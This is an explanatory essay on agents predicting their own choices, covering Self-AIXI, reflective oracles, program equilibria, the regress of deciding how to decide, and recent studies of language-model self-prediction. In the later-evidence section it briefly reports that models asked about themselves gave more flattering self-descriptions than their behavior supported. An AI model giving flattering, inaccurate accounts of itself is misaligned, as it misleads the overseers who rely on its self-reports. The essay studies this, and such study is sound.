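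where V(h) = Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | h)·Q(h, a′).

Here e is what the agent observes next, including a reward r between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The function ξ is the agent's model of its environment, an average over all the environments it considers, weighted by their current probabilities. The function ζ is its self-model, a similar average over policies it might be following. Q is the expected value of taking action a now and then acting as the self-model predicts. AIXI uses the same formula, but V is the maximum of Q over a′ instead of an average weighted by ζ.

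Q and V are defined in terms of each other, but the recursion is a contraction because γ is below 1, so it has exactly one bounded solution. The agent also doesn't need to predict its present action to choose it, because ζ learns from past actions and predicts only later ones.

The agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about its later actions. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be following a policy of always studying or one of never studying. If it considers studying today, then under the formula above it assumes that it will also study tomorrow, much as Ainslie's dieter predicts later choices from each piece of chocolate. Wyeth and colleagues note that one equation in the original paper leaves out this update. An agent using that equation would still give even odds to never studying again, even when considering studying today. They think the omission was unintended,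 because it conflicts with the rest of the paper.

Self-AIXI can come to match AIXI by repeatedly improving on its forecasts of its own actions. It chooses an action that it estimates is at least as good as acting as its self-model, ζ, predicts. The self-model then learns to predict these better actions, and the next choice improves on the new forecast. In experiments with simplified versions of both agents, Catt and colleagues found that the self-predicting version did better in three environments and equally well in two.

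Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the policies in ζ include Self-AIXI's own, since otherwise the self-model might never learn to predict it. They leave open which sets of policies meet this assumption. One can't simply add Self-AIXI's policy to the set, because this changes ζ and therefore the policy.

Wyeth and colleagues fill this gap with their set of reflective-oracle policies, which includes a suitable self-model ζ. A program with the oracle can estimate Q from ζ and choose the best action, so the set also includes a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ. Because ζ gives that version positive probability, ζ learns to predict what the agent does.

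The second assumption concerns what the agent would do after actions it doesn't take. Suppose it can press button A or button B at each step, with γ = 0.9. Pressing B always gives a reward of 0.1. Pressing A gives 1 if the previous press was an A that gave 0, and otherwise gives 0. Leaving out the factor 1 − γ, always pressing B is worth 1 and always pressing A is worth 4.74. But if the agent is convinced that it would return to B after a single A, then pressing A now is worth only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. So it presses B, as it predicted, and never finds out that it would have pressed A a second time.

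The assumption rules out such cases by limiting how much further an untaken action could leave the agent from the best possible value. Roughly, this shortfall after the worst untaken action must average less than 1/γ times the shortfall after the action taken, or 1.11 times here. In the example, the shortfall is 4.26 after A and 3.74 after B, and their ratio of 1.14 exceeds the limit.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition unless the set of policies or environments is unusual. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural, and note that no one has shown it to hold for any combination of a policy set and an environment set. So reflective oracles make Self-AIXI's predictions of its actual behavior accurate in the long run, but no one has yet proved that it comes to act as well as AIXI.

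### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. It treats its own actions as evidence about which policy it is following, but not as evidence about the environment. This is a mistake if the environment contains a copy of the agent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that have a single set of beliefs about whole universes, where a universe is a hypothesis that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates its beliefs after each observation and after each of its own actions. It compares actions by evidential decision theory, so it treats each possible choice as evidence about which universe it is in.

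This requires the agent to assign every action a positive probability. Meulemans and colleagues call this condition a grain of uncertainty, and it prevents the 0/0 that stopped Ruth from comparing her options.

They use a prisoner's dilemma against a copy to show how this affects behavior. If both players cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Against an unrelated player, an agent always gets 1 less by cooperating than by defecting. Against a copy certain to do the same, it gets 1 more. An agent that cares only about the present round should therefore cooperate if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

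Now suppose that two copies play repeatedly without knowing that they are copies. Each starts with a probability of 0.2 that the other is a copy, and otherwise thinks that the other's policy is a random draw from the same prior as its own. Suppose a policy drawn from this prior defects in the first round with probability 0.5, in both of the first two rounds with probability 0.3, and in all of the first three with probability 0.2, provided that the other player defects too. Each round in which the players act alike is evidence that they are copies:

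| Rounds of mutual defection | Probability that the other is a copy | Choice in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | defect |
| 1 | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33 | defect |
| 2 | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.45 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56 | cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both cooperate. But if policies that always defect made up at least a quarter of the prior's weight, mutual defection would never be strong enough evidence, and the copies would defect in every round. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high starting probability because the description of a universe with two identical agents is about half as long as that of one with two different agents of similar complexity.

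The agents' predictions are consistent in both cases. The agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, and those beliefs match what actually happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents in an endlessly repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if they can see each other's moves and their priors have both a grain of uncertainty and a grain of truth. A grain of truth here means that the agent never gives a history less than some fixed fraction of its true probability.

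The true probabilities depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its prior, so changing the prior can change what that prior has to include. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to whole universes to show that suitable priors exist. They also propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, whose hypotheses include programs that use the inductor to make their own predictions.

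The cooperation also depends on evidential decision theory. In every universe the agent considers, the other player's move in the current round is independent of the agent's, so a causal decision theorist with the same beliefs would defect. Once both agents always cooperate, neither sees what would follow a defection, so experience can't correct a wrong belief about it. In games where agents don't know how rewards work, an agent convinced that any change in its behavior would be disastrous may keep a bad policy forever.

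### The choice of oracle

The rules for a reflective oracle usually allow more than one set of answers. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether it outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then output the answer it gets. The oracle can always answer 1, always answer 0, or give each answer half the time, and all three satisfy the rules. For a program that never finishes, the oracle may report any probability.

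This freedom affects what agents do. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. They are safe if they choose the same side. They could both keep left, both keep right, or each choose at random, which would be safe only half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. Krusell and Smith's saver had to assume one of many possible rules for later selves. Here the choice of oracle settles a similar assumption, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't guarantee that it is a good one.

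Several agents must also share an oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that drivers keep left and the other's predicts that they keep right, each oracle may be consistent by itself, but the cars will collide. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They consider it sensible for one agent predicting itself to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about the world.

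Successive selves can want different things even when they share an oracle. The results about AIXI and Self-AIXI don't test this case, because they assume that all the selves agree on rewards and discounting. Cao and Wang's example of the tenant in a bad apartment, for whom repeated prediction never settled, tests what happens when the selves disagree.

Ignoring the small entropy term, suppose each self asks a reflective oracle which action is better, given that all later selves run the same program. If the program moved out with a probability above about 0.485, staying would be better, so the oracle would answer that staying is better and the probability of moving out would be 0, a contradiction. If the probability were lower than that, moving out would be better and the probability would be 1, which is also a contradiction. The oracle must therefore make every self move out with a probability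 of about 0.485, and every self then predicts the others correctly.

At those odds, moving out today and waiting both cost 6. If tomorrow's self were certain to move out, waiting would cost only 5, so today's self would pay up to 1 to bind tomorrow's self to move, even though it has a perfect forecast of tomorrow's odds. Without such a commitment, tomorrow's self will be just as willing to stay as to move, and will wish it could bind the self after it.

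## Stopping the recursion with limits, chance and learned self-models

No program can answer every question that a reflective oracle can, so a real agent that forecasts its choice by running its own procedure has to stop the recursion in some other way. The simplest is to allow a fixed number of nested calls, with a default answer at the bottom:

```
decide(depth):
    if depth is 0:
        return "leave it"
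    forecast = decide(depth − 1)
    return the best action, given forecast
```

The default is a base case, like Wednesday in Ruth's original problem. But on Wednesday Ruth had no later decision to predict, so backward induction started from a correct answer. The default is only a guess, and it can affect every answer computed from it.

Suppose again that Ruth enjoys surprising herself, so she files if she predicts that she won't and leaves the return if she predicts that she will file. At depth 0 the program returns "leave it", at depth 1 "file", at depth 2 "leave it", and so on. Ruth therefore files only if the limit is odd. A default of "file" would reverse this. Raising the limit doesn't help, because a limit of 1,001 gives the same answer as a limit of 1, and the forecast is wrong at every depth above 0.

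The same thing happens in Damascus if the man and Death both run this kind of program, with "stay" as the default. Suppose Death simulates the man with a limit of 6 and so waits in Damascus. If the man's own limit is 7, he goes to Aleppo and survives. If it is 8, he stays and dies, even though his limit is higher than Death's.

How much the default matters depends on the problem. For the weaker contrarian, whose response is a contraction, any default leads to a value close to 2/3 after enough levels. But if a prediction makes itself true, as may happen with self-confidence, the default passes unchanged to the top level and decides the outcome.

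### Stopping at random

A fixed limit causes a further problem when programs predict each other, because a program can use the depth to detect whether its choice is real. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate at every lower depth, where another program is only simulating it, and defect at the top.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, replaces the count with chance. The setting is a game in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown in 2004 that two programs can sustain cooperation if each cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but this fails if the two differ by a single character. Oesterheld's program needs only to run its opponent:

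```
fair(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(fair)
```

Two copies of this program always cooperate, because the last call cooperates and every call above it copies that answer. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. With ε = 0.05 and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects against this one earns 3 in 5 percent of games and 1 in the rest. It averages 1.1, compared with 2 for mutual cooperation.

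The expected number of calls, E, is easy to work out. The first call always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another call that faces the same odds. So

E = 1 + (1 − ε)·E, which gives E = 1/ε.

At ε = 0.05 the average is 20 calls, and fewer than 1 percent of runs need more than 100.

Random stopping also removes the dependence on odd and even limits. Suppose that Ruth files by default with probability ε, and otherwise simulates herself once and does the opposite. If x is her probability of filing, then

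x = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − x), which gives x = 1/(2 − ε).

At ε = 0.05 this is about 0.513, close to the 1/2 that a reflective oracle would give. The simulated Ruth has the same odds as the real one, so the odds are a fixed point. But in 95 percent of runs, Ruth still does the opposite of the forecast she receives.

This works for any response to a single simulated answer. If the simulated probability changes by some amount, the resulting probability changes by at most 1 − ε times that amount. The mapping from the first to the second is therefore a contraction and has exactly one fixed point. A smaller ε makes the default less common but the calculation longer. If the response is to copy the forecast, the default still determines the outcome.

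### When each call needs several simulations

An agent that compares two actions by simulating its next self after each of them needs two simulations per call. So does a player with two opponents. If each call that doesn't stop makes m simulations, the expected number of calls is multiplied by m(1 − ε) at each level, and the expected total is

1 + m(1 − ε) + [m(1 − ε)]² + …

The expected total number of calls is finite only if m(1 − ε) is below 1. With m = 2 and ε = 0.05, this multiplier is 1.9, and the expected number of calls at the tenth level alone is 613. With m = 2, the agent would have to use its default more than half the time to bring the multiplier below 1.

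Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, show that the process may also never finish. Let h_t be the probability that no chain of calls goes more than t levels below the first. A call finishes within that depth if it stops immediately or if both of its simulations finish within t − 1 levels, so

h_0 = ε and h_t = ε + (1 − ε)·h_{t−1}².

At ε = 0.05 the values are 0.05, 0.0524, 0.0526 and so on, approaching a solution of h = ε + (1 − ε)h². This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). The sequence starts below the smaller one and can't pass it, so the process halts with a probability of only 0.05/0.95, or about 5 percent. Lowering ε to reduce reliance on the default makes halting even less likely.

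Each simulation stops or continues independently of the others, so some branch nearly always continues. Cooper and colleagues prevent this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count T is 0, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it simulates all the players at every earlier step, giving them the same list with some of its first entries removed. Their counts are smaller than T, so no chain of calls can go deeper than T levels. A simulated program can't detect that it is in a simulation, because a shortened list looks like any other list.

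A program that eventually finishes can still take a long time. At ε = 0.05, the average T is 19. With that T and three players, a program that repeated every simulation from scratch would need 4^19 calls, or about 275 billion. If it stored each result for reuse, it would need only 57 simulations, one for each player at each earlier step.

Shared randomness also lets programs sustain more kinds of cooperation. With it, any payoffs the players could jointly achieve are possible in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Cooper and colleagues prove that this isn't true in general if the programs have only private randomness and learn about each other only by simulation. A program could then choose to cooperate unless its own count is high, and the others would notice the defection only if their counts were higher still.

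An agent that predicts only itself avoids this difficulty because it can draw T once, before it starts, and pass the number down to its simulations. This amounts to choosing a depth limit at random.

### Deciding how to decide

Limits and stopping probabilities must also be chosen. An agent could work out the best ε, but it would then have to decide how long to spend working it out, and so on.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, gives an example with two actions. The first pays $100. The second pays $200 if a certain 500-digit number is not prime, and nothing if it is. The agent knows the number but not whether it is prime. If it thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the number is not prime, the second action is worth $80, so without testing the number the agent should take the $100. Testing the number first is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = $140, minus the cost of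 the test.

Suppose the test is equally likely to cost $10 or $70. Its average cost is $40, so testing is worth $100, no better than taking the money. If the agent learns the cost first, it can skip an expensive test, which raises the expected value to 0.5 × 130 + 0.5 × 100 = $115. The agent should therefore pay up to $15 to learn the cost, unless it is unsure how to find that out.

Lipman treats this regress as a search for a fixed point. He starts with the set of actions and adds every procedure for resolving the agent's uncertainty about them. The agent may be uncertain about these procedures too, so he adds every procedure for resolving that uncertainty, and so on. A fixed point is a set that already contains every procedure for resolving uncertainty about its own members.

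Even infinitely many rounds may not include every procedure. A procedure could carry out one calculation from the first round, then one from the second, and so on, so that it doesn't belong to any single round. Lipman therefore collects the results of all these rounds and adds further rounds after them, using the mathematics of sequences that continue past infinity. He proves that such a sequence eventually stops adding anything new. The agent then faces a well-defined choice among all its options, including every way of thinking further, and Lipman assumes that it picks the option it perceives as best.

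The proof requires a limit on how much information a single calculation can use, though the limit may be infinite. Without it, there would always be more possible calculations than the agent's uncertainty could cover, so there would be no fixed point. Lipman also assumes that adding new options doesn't change how the agent perceives the old ones.

This result justifies a way of modeling agents, but it doesn't show how an agent could stop the recursion. The economist carries out the infinite construction, while the agent simply has perceptions. Those perceptions may be badly wrong, and the option that looks best to the agent may even be a calculation that never ends.

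People stop deliberating about how to decide at some finite point, and in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin asks what makes this rational. Lin's answer is that an agent may stop when further thought about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions. In the example, the agent could take the $100 as soon as it saw no clearly worthwhile way to investigate the test. This assumes that the agent reaches such a point and can recognise it without another round of deliberation. The word "obviously" matters because a rule that required the agent to prove that more thought wasn't worthwhile would restart the regress.

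### A self-model learned from behavior

An agent can also avoid running itself by learning to predict its choices from its past behavior, as Hibbard's self-modelling agent and Self-AIXI do. Researchers have measured how well this works in language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage or answer a question. A language model can't run itself on a second question and check the result while it is answering the first.

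Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character of the answer or whether the model would choose the option that favored wealth. The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave each model the prompt in a separate session and compared its answer with the prediction.

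At first, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then finetuned them, or trained them further, on 30,000 facts about their own behavior. On datasets that this training didn't include, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

A model might improve in this way by learning patterns that any observer could learn. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same facts about the first model. Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5 percent accuracy, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama with only 31.8 percent accuracy. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 percent accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 percent. Extra training examples didn't close the gap.

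In another experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on another model's answers, without telling it anything about its new behavior. Its predictions about itself matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent. Predictions based on a memorized record of its past would have matched the old behavior more often.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally computes the beginning of its answer and then extracts the property it was asked about. If so, this learned self-model includes a very short simulation. That would explain why the models couldn't predict the length of a response or the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they would change an answer when asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o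 was right about Llama 76.5 percent.

### Later evidence

Later studies disagree about whether models have special knowledge of themselves. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's statements about itself matched its own probabilities no better than would be expected from another model with nearly identical knowledge. This casts doubt on comparisons between dissimilar models, where a model may predict itself best only because the others resemble it less. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but denies that this shows explicit awareness of their own processing.

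In other tests, models without special training predicted their own behavior poorly. In Ezra, Weizman and Azaria's *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models had to predict which words they would list as associations of a given word. The best model was right 63 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) suggests this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

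Two newer papers also provide evidence for self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behavior help others predict that behavior more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) find that models on average predict themselves better than other models predict them, without finetuning for the task.

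The largest negative result is from *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), in which Blandfort and Pawar asked 12 models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, across nine sets of tests. The table shows the correlation between different forecasts and a model's actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
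| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of other models' forecasts about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |

So the models seemed to be describing AI systems in general. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering, and the most advanced models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

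This doesn't contradict Binder and colleagues' main result, because the two studies asked models for different things. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the earlier training, a Llama model's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but its accuracy about its general tendencies hardly changed. They suggest that a model may already compute its next answer while processing the prompt, but that no single computation contains a tendency across many situations.

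Training a model to predict its general tendencies created another problem, because the training changed those tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a search for a fixed point, a model whose training record is still accurate after the training. After one round, a Gemma model had changed little and was close to a fixed point. A Llama model had changed about five times as much, and its self-descriptions partly matched its behavior from before the training. One round doesn't show whether repeated training would converge.

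In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would affect their answers. For instance, renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced how often one model misstated the function's range from 26 of 30 attempts to 1 of 30. Training improved the predictions, even for prompts from a source not in the training data. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the models used introspection to make these predictions.

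An accurate model of an agent's behavior can be separate from the agent. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a separately trained forecaster predicted a model's behavior better than much larger models that read the same record of the model's reasoning. In a control experiment, a model that read the record of its own reasoning did worse than both the forecaster and the larger models.

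### Predicting a change in preferences

Nearly all these tests check whether a model can predict what it would do as it is now. A naive agent in Strotz's sense could pass them, because it can know exactly what it would choose today and still be wrong about what it will want next month.

Another experiment by Naphade and colleagues comes closest to measuring whether models can forecast changes in their own preferences. They gave models difficult ethical dilemmas and asked them to predict, without reasoning first, what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. It may have partly anticipated a change of mind, or the request for a forecast may simply have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. In a smaller model, the researchers found that this request spread the model's attention more widely over the text, which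 accounted for about a quarter of the shift in its answer. Reasoning can also change a model's choice without changing its values.

Other studies measure changes in models without asking the models to forecast them. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7 percent of cases when another model presented it with relevant facts. Goel, Kim and colleagues train an add-on that makes a finetuned model describe how the finetuning changed it, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) continues this work. These descriptions come after the change, as did the predictions of GPT-4o's new behavior.

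No published study appears to have asked a model to predict how its preferences would change, then changed them and checked the prediction. A fair test would compare the model's forecast with the guess that nothing will change and with a forecast by another model that had the same information. It would also have to keep the forecast out of the later training, because including the forecast could help cause the predicted change.
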